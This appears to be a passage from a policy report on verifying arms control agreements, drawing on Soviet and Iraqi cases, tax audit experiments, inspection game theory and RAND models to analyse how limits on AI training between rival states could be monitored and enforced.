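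The security requirement, however, limits how intrusive inspections can be. Inspectors may learn where bases are, how weak the army is or who might join a coup, and any of this makes attacking more attractive to the inspecting state. An agreement fails if it cannot give the inspecting state at least as much as it could get by exploiting what it has learned, and the inspected state at least as much as it could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming. No agreement is possible when transparency requires more inspection than is safe.

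Without this conflict, an agreement is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state can open up until cheating is almost certain to be noticed at once. This result depends on the model's short rounds and quick detection. It is consistent with the earlier example, where certain detection failed to deter because it came after the cheater had already gained.

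### Evidence from the superpowers

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The estimate is quoted in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in a disarmament proposal to the United Nations in 1959. The same year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, so it evidently did not object to inspection as such.

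Many of the agreements that followed avoided inspectors. SALT I limited long-range missiles after a similar proposal had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites that could by then count missile silos. Similarly, the great powers limited battleships in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s because spies could see them under construction. They could not agree on limits for aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also opposed inspections for fear of revealing how little equipment it had.

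The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to monitor because the missiles were mobile and satellites could lose track of them. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that the United States could not accept Soviet inspectors around its stealth and radar technology. They later settled on close monitoring of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military strength.

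This is good evidence that inspection design can relax the trade-off, and the designers of AI inspections hope to do something similar. It also shows a weakness in the theory, because how dangerous an inspection seems depends partly on who is judging, and refusals are not always sincere. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

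### How well the theory explains Iraq

Saddam had good reason to fear inspectors. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but an inspection would also have shown how his guards protected him. The same security organisation was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and keeping him alive. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites tied to his security, and that Saddam and his officials discussed the danger in recorded meetings. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

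The theory explains the disputes over palaces in the late 1990s well, but not much of Iraq's earlier behaviour. Hiding papers about weapons that no longer existed did not protect Saddam from a coup. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues more convincingly that in that period Iraq feared punishment for whatever it admitted and doubted that honesty would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that his enemies had given nothing in return for Iraq's concessions, "not even a piece of bread". His regime generally confessed to what it believed others already knew, which is why Kamil's defection produced so many confessions. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, confirmed Saddam's suspicion by rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

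In both accounts, the American government could not make a believable promise, either to refrain from using what inspectors learned or to lift sanctions. Without a believable promise to lift sanctions, an agreement would also fail in Coe and Vaynman's model, however good the inspections, because a state that expects no reward for complying loses nothing when it is caught.

Neither account easily explains why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, and the chapter concedes that its own theory fails here. The trade-off could explain the decision if the threat of invasion made him value secrecy less than the small chance of avoiding war, but that is a guess about his reasoning.

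A more serious problem is that the model assumes both sides know how good the monitoring is and how much each stands to lose from it, which they did not in Iraq. Washington underrated Saddam's fear of assassination and had little faith in the inspectors. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam felt that the United States must know the true state of his weapons programmes because he knew it himself. If so, he overrated American intelligence and saw too little need to prove that the weapons were gone.

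## Soviet treaty violations: what happened after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the nuclear test ban debate focused too much on detection. While at RAND, Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He made the argument to a wider audience in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs essay, "After Detection—What?" Two later Soviet violations tested it. Other governments suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme for ten years before they had good proof, while American satellites found an illegal radar before it was finished.

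### Why a cheat may get away with it after being caught

Iklé wrote that a nation will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The cheat's sum therefore needs another term. Let r be the cheat's estimate of the chance that the others will respond once they have caught it. If they do nothing, the cheat keeps its gain, so cheating does not pay when

p × r ≥ G/(G + L).

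If G and L are equal, the chance of detection times the chance of a response has to reach 50% to deter cheating. A party that expects only a 40% chance of a response will cheat even if it is certain that the others will notice.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected weak responses to violations. The injured government may not want to risk other plans that depend on good relations with the violator. It also needs evidence that the public will accept as authoritative and impartial. The world soon forgets violations, and the violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. Iklé also expected people who feared nuclear war to resist any military response.

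Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. "Restorative" measures return the military balance to where it would have been without the agreement, so a cheat that is caught loses almost nothing. L is then close to zero, and the required probability of detection and response is close to 100%. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied, but they require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and accept the danger of a faster arms race. A would-be cheat may reasonably doubt that a democracy will do both.

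### Biological weapons: ten years from suspicion to proof

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It had no inspectors. A party that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and expanded its programme. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, said that three ministries (defence, agriculture and health) and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, together ran 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large military test site.

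In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because people can catch anthrax by eating infected livestock. Western scientists disagreed about which account to believe, and none of them could visit. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible, went to the city. The team worked out where the victims had been on the likely day of the leak, and almost all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

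Meanwhile, the American government had damaged its own credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Some scientists thought that the main physical evidence, a "yellow rain" on leaves and rocks, was bee droppings. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded from this episode that the United States could not be trusted to get its evidence right. A failed accusation can thus lower r for later violations, including real ones.

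Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in October 1989 while attending a scientific conference abroad. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), he said that his team had made an airborne form of plague that could survive outside the laboratory and that his institute had worked on cruise missiles that would spray germs.

Britain and the United States protested privately. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes Soviet documents that show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up and rebuffing the protests. Western governments were then negotiating with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, over German unification and long-range nuclear weapons, and a public scandal could have weakened him. This was the situation Iklé had described, although the restraint may have been wise.

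Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, admitted the programme in 1992, and that September Russia promised Britain and the United States that it would end the work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States that autumn. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme's full scale emerged only through the two defections.

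The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for four years when people fell ill in Sverdlovsk, for 14 when Pasechnik defected, and for 17 when Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed. By then the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, without facing any specific penalty for the programme. It is not obvious what the penalty would have been. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them, so it was not going to respond by building new ones.

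It is also unclear what the Soviet Union hoped to gain. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 900-page standard history, lists the motive and the intended targets among the questions that remain open. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, rejects one possible explanation, that American disinformation had pushed Moscow into the violation.

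### Krasnoyarsk: six years from proof to admission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Its negotiators worried that a country could secretly stockpile interceptors and then deploy them quickly, but the large radars such a defence needs take five to seven years to build and cannot be hidden from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward.

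In July 1983 an American satellite found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for a think tank generally sceptical of such agreements, reports that construction had probably begun in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence had therefore missed a building more than 80 metres tall for a year or more. Its satellites may have been inadequate, or analysts may have had no reason to search that region.

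Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty did not restrict. But its antenna pointed towards the horizon and could not detect objects overhead, and even critics of President Reagan's policy found the explanation unconvincing. Officials in Moscow did not believe it either, and conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

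Former Soviet officials say the military needed to close a gap in its early-warning network, and that a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been very expensive to build on because of the permafrost. They say they expected the Americans to find the radar at Krasnoyarsk soon after work began and to treat it as a minor technical breach. If this is true, p was close to 1 and the violation went ahead because r was low. But these officials had an interest in making the breach look minor, and some in the Pentagon thought the Soviet Union chose the site so that the radar could guide interceptors. The CIA judged in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, which fits the officials' account better but does not exclude a second use.

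The United States raised the issue of the radar within months, in the commission the two countries had set up to discuss compliance, but this achieved nothing. A US defence secretary, quoted by Roberts, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations were swept. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general rather than to the radar specifically. Koch and colleagues found no sign that his government considered economic sanctions.

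The Reagan administration's main threat was to refuse further agreements. In March 1987 it told Congress that compliance with past commitments was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The episode supports a complaint by Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican who had advised on the SALT talks, that democracies come to value the arms control process more than compliance. The United States went further in August 1988, declaring that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also said it might declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty, but it never declared one.

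Soviet offers improved gradually. In 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and England. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 they offered to dismantle the radar if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Gorbachev next suggested turning the site into an international space centre, and in September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar clearly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), he defended the decision as a way to save the treaty and make a strategic arms agreement possible. Demolition began in 1990, and the two countries signed START the following year.

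Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his generals. It is hard to tell from one case which mattered more. Gorbachev's government gave way over the radar but lied about biological weapons when Britain and the United States protested in 1990. The protests over the radar were public and tied to an agreement Gorbachev wanted. Nobody could deny that the radar existed, whereas a biological weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine institute.

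The Soviet Union also gained nothing from the radar, which never entered service. Construction was so slow that the Americans, though late to discover the radar, still found it in time and could spend six years arguing about it. The United States was also the only other party to the treaty. Its allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were not much alarmed by it, and Koch and colleagues doubt that they would have held out for its removal. Under a training limit with many parties, those not threatened by a violation might likewise not insist that it be corrected.

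### Knowing and not saying

A state that discovers a violation may have good reasons to keep quiet. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Evidence that would convince other governments often reveals how the state obtained it, and the cheat can then arrest the spy, change its codes or move the work underground. The United States could discuss Krasnoyarsk openly with little risk to its intelligence sources, since Moscow already knew that American satellites photographed Siberia. Pasechnik was safe in Britain by the time his information mattered, but a scientist still working in his institute would have been in great danger. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international agency can ease the problem if it can receive intelligence and protect it, as the IAEA learned to do. Publicity can also do harm, because other parties may decide to break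 the rule once they learn that somebody else is breaking it.

Secrecy, however, weakens deterrence. Suppose a hidden method gives monitors a 60% chance of catching a covert project, but the would-be cheat believes the chance is 20%. If the monitors reveal the method, the cheat takes precautions, and the actual and perceived chances both become 40%. If it would lose twice as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a perceived chance above 33% deters it, so revealing the method prevents the violation. If it would lose only as much as it would gain, only a perceived chance above 50% deters it. It then cheats whether or not the monitors reveal the method, and revealing it makes the project harder to catch.

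Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied when to reveal secret military capabilities in general. They think a state should be more willing to reveal a capability when it has others that can do the same job and when its rival would struggle to counter it. Satellite photography of very large buildings meets both conditions fairly well, while a single informant in a chip company meets neither.

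### Missiles, microbes and data centres

The lack of inspectors was only one reason biology was harder to police than missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether the two uses share a development path, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if the technology is also highly integrated, that closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

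In 1964, when talks on a freeze failed, long-range missiles still looked too much like space rockets to monitor easily. By the 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges while civilian rockets stood on open launch pads, so the satellites that Coe and Vaynman credit for SALT I could tell them apart. Monitoring rockets also revealed little else, because they had few uses.

Biological weapons are microscopic, and some of the agents also have peaceful uses. Specialised military units handle the weapons, but the civilian uses are spread across medicine, farming and industry. To rule out a weapons programme, inspectors would therefore have to look closely at laboratories full of commercial secrets. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into peaceful and military uses, but it is expensive and kept apart from most other activities, which helps explain why states accept IAEA inspectors.

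Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". Arms control failed for almost every technology they put there, including drones and cyber weapons. This suggests that the combination hinders arms control, but they did the scoring themselves, and states may have had other reasons to refuse limits on those weapons. Their list also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it has no score for AI data centres.

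By their criteria, a data centre would probably fall in the dead zone. A large one is easy to see, but from outside, a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work, and the operator can switch between them by loading different software. Integration is high and rising, because the same buildings may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Developers could lower it by keeping large training runs in separate buildings, so that inspectors would see less of the other work.

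The ABM Treaty shows one way to make violations easier to tell from legal activity. Its negotiators regulated where an early-warning radar stood and which way it faced, so that no one had to judge what it could do. A cap on cluster size would help monitors in the same way but give them less time. The operator of a legal cluster could begin forbidden training within hours and might finish within months, whereas the Americans took at least a year to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and choose their responses before signing an agreement. Parties to a training limit would have little choice but to do so, whether they planned to impose sanctions, resume their own training or, as some strategists propose, use sabotage.

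## Audit experiments and inspection games: whether belief in detection is enough

Deterrence depends on what a potential violator believes, so it may seem enough to convince every government that the monitors would catch it cheating, while spending little on the ability to do so. Nobody has tested this on governments in a controlled experiment, but tax agencies have tested something similar on thousands of citizens. Game theorists have also worked out how much an inspector gains when the other side believes its announcements.

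### Letters from the tax office

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and, by design, did not audit the rest. The auditors found that filers had hidden roughly 40% of the income for which the agency relied on their own reports, such as the profits of a small business, but well under 1% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties also reported. The following year, the agency wrote to randomly chosen filers from both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. A comparison group received no letter.

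People who received a letter declared more self-reported income than people who did not, and letters warning of a certain audit had a larger effect than letters warning of a 50% chance. People audited the year before also declared more. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed how much people declared of the income that third parties reported.

The letters come close to testing belief alone, because the auditors were equally able to find hidden income in each group. Belief did change behaviour, at least for one filing season. But the letters had no effect where cheating was already rarest. A Danish employee who leaves out a salary knows that the agency already holds a figure that contradicts the return. Real detection that everybody understood was already deterring cheating there.

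Minnesota had sent similar letters earlier. In January 1995 the state's revenue commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that the department would closely examine their 1994 returns, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department then examined the returns. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, compared the recipients with about 3,450 taxpayers who had received no letter. Among people with incomes up to $100,000, the letter raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, about 6% each. The sample overrepresented business owners and low earners, and Coleman's estimate for the whole population below that income is smaller, at $41 in additional tax.

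Most of the effect came from people with business or farm income who paid tax in instalments. They paid $186 more, and everybody else paid $36 more. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, also found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade.

High earners reacted differently. In a 1998 paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, the same three economists reported that the income declared by high earners who got the letter "fell sharply" relative to the comparison group. Coleman was more cautious, because large incomes vary so much from year to year that the average fall of $1,945 had a standard error of about $30,000. A statistical test that extreme incomes do not distort showed a modest fall, although some high earners declared more than before. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

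Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that high earners treat an audit as a negotiation. A wealthy taxpayer with good advisers may expect the auditors to miss something, and so report too little on the tax return as an opening bid. Iraq dealt with UN inspectors similarly, admitting mainly to what it thought they already knew.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence* (2013), a review of the evidence on what deters crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that putting more police on the streets consistently does so, while lengthening prison sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research agency of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A review published by the research company NSI (2024) ranks certainty first,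 the speed of punishment second and its severity last.

The cheat's expected payoff explains part of this. Suppose a cheat gains 4 if nobody notices, loses 6 if caught, and believes the chance of being caught is 30%. Cheating is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Raising the loss by a third, to 8, reduces that to 0.4. Raising the perceived chance of detection by a third, to 40%, reduces it to zero. Detection has the larger effect because a cheat that is caught also forfeits the gain.

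Some of Nagin's findings on deterrence may not apply to governments. His evidence on severity concerns people who already faced long sentences, and an extra year in prison may hardly matter to someone who does not expect to go to prison. A government facing possible sanctions on its whole economy might take severity more seriously. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows his claim, arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters, rather than the severity of the punishment. But an arrest itself harms the person arrested, whereas the Soviet Union lost little when the United States found its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

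Direct evidence about belief is also limited. Nagin's 2013 review lists measuring how people perceive the risk of punishment as a priority for future research.

### An inspector who cannot be trusted to inspect

Tax experiments take the agency's behaviour as given, but an inspector also has interests and may save money by not inspecting. Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

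In the simplest version, a party to an agreement either complies or violates it, and an inspector either visits or does not. A visit always reveals a violation. As before, the party gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 6 if caught. The inspector loses 1 if it visits a party that complies, 4 in all if it catches a violation, and 10 if it misses one. Each cell of the table gives the inspected party's result first and the inspector's second.

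| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 0, −1 | −6, −4 |
| Inspector stays at home | 0, 0 | +4, −10 |

If the inspector and the party choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable. An inspector who expects compliance does not visit, and a party that expects no visit violates. An inspector who expects a violation visits, and a party that expects a visit complies. In equilibrium, each therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

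The party expects the same payoff from violating as from complying when the inspector visits 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. This is the break-even rate G/(G + L). Let v be the chance of a violation. The inspector's expected loss is 1 + 3v if it visits and 10v if it doesn't, and the two are equal when v is 1/7. The party therefore violates one time in seven, and the inspector's expected loss is about 1.43 whether or not it visits.

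Harsher punishment does not reduce violations in this version of the game. If the cheat's loss doubles to 12, the inspector needs to visit only 25% of the time, but the party still violates one time in seven, because the inspector's costs determine that rate. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations. If a visit costs the inspector 0.3 instead of 1, a caught violation costs 3.3, and the violation rate falls to about 4%.

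The result changes if the inspector can commit in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that the inspector may announce its probability of visiting before the inspected party acts. The inspected party has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. If the inspector announces 41% and the inspected party believes it, the expected payoff from violating is 0.59 × 4 − 0.41 × 6 = −0.1, so the inspected party complies. The inspector's average loss is now only 0.41, although it visits almost exactly as often as before.

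This is the best case for relying on belief in detection, and the party's belief is true. The inspector still has to visit 41% of the time, even though it expects to find nothing. If it recognises a violation only four times in five, it has to visit more often, at least half the time.

### When the visits run out

Treaties often cap the number of inspections, as the proposals for three or seven a year in the test ban talks would have done. The inspected party can therefore count how many remain.

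von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a game in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods. Suppose it has one visit for two periods, and the party, with the same gain of 4 and loss of 6, plans at most one violation. The average rate of 50% is well above the break-even rate of 40%, but it does not deter. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should use its visit in the first period two times in seven. If it does, the party can violate safely in the second. If the inspector saves the visit, the first period was safe. Either way, the party can expect to gain about 1.14.

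Von Stengel shows that an inspector's commitment keeps a party compliant only while visits remain. The inspector would do better without a cap on visits. If it decides each period separately, with a 41% chance of visiting, the party can never be sure of avoiding a visit. This takes only 0.82 visits on average, but it sometimes takes two, which a quota of one forbids. Negotiators who want to limit the burden of inspections could therefore agree on an average rate and a public lottery instead of a fixed number of visits.

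The inspector can also avoid the problem if the party cannot observe inspections. A single satellite pass, made in one of the two periods at random, gives a 50% chance of detection in each, and the party never learns whether the pass has already happened.

Von Stengel also allows the cheat several violations, as when a state steals nuclear material bit by bit and gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. If the penalty at each stage is proportional to the reward at that stage, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have succeeded. This matters because the inspector would not know that number.

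### Bluffing

An inspector who announces a 41% chance of inspection but never turns up has no costs, as long as the other side believes the announcement. Game theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the inspector keeps its word. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), which allows for false alarms, also assumes that the inspector tells the other side its procedures and that these look plausible. In practice, something has to hold the inspector to its announcement, such as a treaty with a fixed schedule or a budget reserved for inspections.

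A bluff works best when it has to last only briefly and the audience cannot check it. A tax letter announcing an audit meets both conditions, because taxpayers file before they learn whether they will be audited. Publicity can also help. In February 1995 a St. Paul newspaper ran a story headlined "Many upset over letter hinting audit", and Coleman thinks that, if it had any effect, it probably made the threat more credible. An empty threat would have received the same publicity.

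A bluff becomes much harder to keep up over several years. If an inspector announces a 41% chance of a visit each quarter and never comes, the other side can count the quarters without a visit. Six in a row would happen only about 4% of the time if the announcement were true.

Visits that find nothing can also do harm. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants complied more after audits that uncovered much of their undeclared income, and less after audits that uncovered little. Those who had already been relatively honest reacted most strongly. Nagin's work on crime, as quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), similarly finds that experienced offenders see less risk of punishment than novices do, and that people's own success at avoiding arrest affects how much risk they see. Iraq's scientists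 had years of such experience before 1991, because inspectors regularly visited their declared reactors and left satisfied.

A government can also test the monitors on purpose. Suppose monitors would notice only 10% of small violations, but have convinced a government that there is a 90% chance they would notice 60% and a 10% chance they would notice 10%. The government therefore expects them to notice 55%. If it carries out a slightly oversized training run, with an excuse ready, and nobody complains, its estimate falls to 50%. A second run without complaint lowers the estimate to 42%, and a third to 32%, which is below the break-even rate of 40%. The monitors would miss all three runs 73% of the time.

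A state that notices a violation may keep quiet to protect its sources, so silence does not prove that the violation went undetected. That uncertainty helps a bluff about detection last somewhat longer, but it also weakens the deterrent effect of good monitoring.

Monitors who can find violations benefit from the same process, because each small breach they promptly report raises everyone's estimate of the chance of detection. They could also hold trials in which one party hides a cluster of chips by agreement and the monitors try to find it. A bluffing monitor would have to avoid such trials, which might lead the other parties to doubt its ability.

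### Why a bluff reassures nobody else

A bluff helps deter cheating but does little to assure honest states that others are complying. The honest state in the earlier example, which began 30% sure that its rival was cheating, stayed in the agreement only because it thought the monitors would catch three quarters of violations. If it knows that they catch only 10%, a clean report lowers its suspicion only to 28%, and it leaves.

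The monitors would therefore have to deceive the honest parties as well as the cheats. This is hard in a joint inspectorate, whose members pay for the staff and equipment and can see how little there is. If the honest parties later discovered the deception, they would lose their assurance all at once, because they could no longer trust any of the clean reports they had received.

A state that exaggerates its ability to detect violations may be fairly confident that its rival believes the bluff and is therefore complying. But the bluff gives the rival no assurance that the first state is complying. If both are bluffing, each knows from its own conduct how easy it is to exaggerate what its intelligence can detect, and so has some reason to doubt the other's claims.

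Minnesota's tax department tested a message aimed at this kind of doubt. It told about 20,000 other taxpayers by letter that, contrary to what many people believed, most of their neighbours did not cheat. The letter cited federal audits showing that people who filed returns voluntarily paid 93% of the income tax they owed. Coleman found that it modestly raised reported income and tax. This is weak evidence that assurance works because, as Coleman acknowledges, some recipients may have taken any letter from the tax department as a hint of an audit. In any case, the department could make the claim only because auditors had checked returns.

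### From taxpayers to governments

Tax agencies deal with many people and can tolerate some evasion. If a letter persuades half of the evaders to pay, the agency has done well. A training limit might have only two or three parties with both the means and the motive to break it, and one successful violation could defeat its purpose. An average effect across thousands of taxpayers gives little idea of what one government would do.

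Governments are also harder to fool than taxpayers. A taxpayer knows little about how the tax office chooses whom to audit, which is probably why a letter can change behaviour so easily. A government has intelligence services that can estimate how good the monitors are, and may have its own citizens working in the inspectorate. The taxpayers in these experiments who most resemble governments are Minnesota's high earners, who have advisers and room to negotiate, and the threat seems to have backfired with them. But the analysis included fewer than 600 of them, so the result is a reason for caution and not enough to predict how governments would respond.

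Third-party reporting looks more promising. The closest equivalents for a training limit would be chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' records of who used how much computing power. Danish employers usually have no reason to hide an employee's salary, but a chip maker or cloud company may answer to the government that wants to cheat, so its records deserve less trust. Records kept by a company in another country would be closer to the Danish case.

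Timing also matters more for limits on AI training than for taxes. A tax office that discovers evasion three years late can still collect the money with interest, but a government that has finished a forbidden model keeps what it has learned. *Timely inspection and deterrence* is an early attempt to model games with a "critical time", the longest delay in detection that still meets an agreement's objectives. A critical time can require many more inspections. Suppose a secret training run takes 30 days and leaves no trace afterwards, and inspectors have a 41% chance of visiting once, on a random day, in each 90-day quarter. The chance that a visit falls during the run is only about 14%. To keep that chance above the break-even rate of 40%, inspectors would need a 41% chance of visiting in every 30-day period, or about three times as many visits.

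## RAND's model of two rivals who may cheat in secret

Most inspection games assume that an inspector who catches a cheat can still punish it. But a state that secretly won the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military work, might become too powerful for its rivals to punish. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon built a game around this problem in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) to study when two rival states can both hold back from AGI even though neither can directly observe whether the other complies.

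The game has two stages. In the first, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, which is divided into periods and lasts until AGI arrives, each state chooses in every period whether to comply, race openly or cheat covertly. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats now may suffer for it in a later period, but only if AGI has not arrived by then.

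### Oversight at home

Sytsma and Moon found that rivals cannot credibly commit to restraint without domestic oversight, even when both want to. A government usually knows how many missiles its army has, because it paid for them. But in the United States, private companies train the leading AI models. If a rival asked about a suspicious data centre, a government that did not know what was being trained there could only repeat what the company told it.

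Sytsma and Moon therefore advise states to treat registries of computing power, licensing, audits of facilities and incident reports as "security architecture, not just regulation". A state that keeps such records can show them to a rival later. Records that cover many companies and sites are also harder to fake, because they have to agree with one another. To limit what a rival learns from these records, they recommend investing in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, and in hardware whose reports a rival can trust.

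Domestic oversight guards against a company that breaks the limit without its government's knowledge. But governments can also cheat knowingly, as Soviet leaders did when they lied about their biological weapons programme. If a government runs the covert project itself, its rival still needs evidence from sources that the government does not control.

Oversight also costs money and exposes secrets, and it does little to support an agreement unless the rival builds its own. Sytsma and Moon found that restraint can fail when one state doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable, even if both would prefer restraint. As an invented example, suppose oversight costs each state 1 and a working agreement is worth 4 to each. If both build oversight, each gains 3. If only one does, it loses 1, and if neither does, neither gains or loses anything. A state therefore expects to gain from building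 only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will build too. If oversight costs 3, that threshold rises to 75%. Two states that would both gain from an agreement can therefore fail to reach one, and better detection does not help them because there is no agreement to monitor.

Oversight may also cost one state more than the other. If it costs one state 1 and the other 3, the agreement depends on the second state's confidence. Sytsma and Moon suggest that a state could lower its rival's cost through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. In this example, a state that spent 1 to cut its rival's cost from 3 to 2 would lower the confidence the rival needs from 75% to 50%, and would still come out 2 ahead if the agreement went through.

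### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How closely a state needs watching depends on whether it would want to race while its rival held back. An earlier RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reduced this question to one inequality.

In RAND's basic game, two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration means spending less on reducing risk, so if either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as a loss of control over the AI. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c.

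If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows what a country can expect when the cost of catastrophe is 1 and when it is 3.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5 instead of the 6 it would have if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and others call it a trust dilemma.

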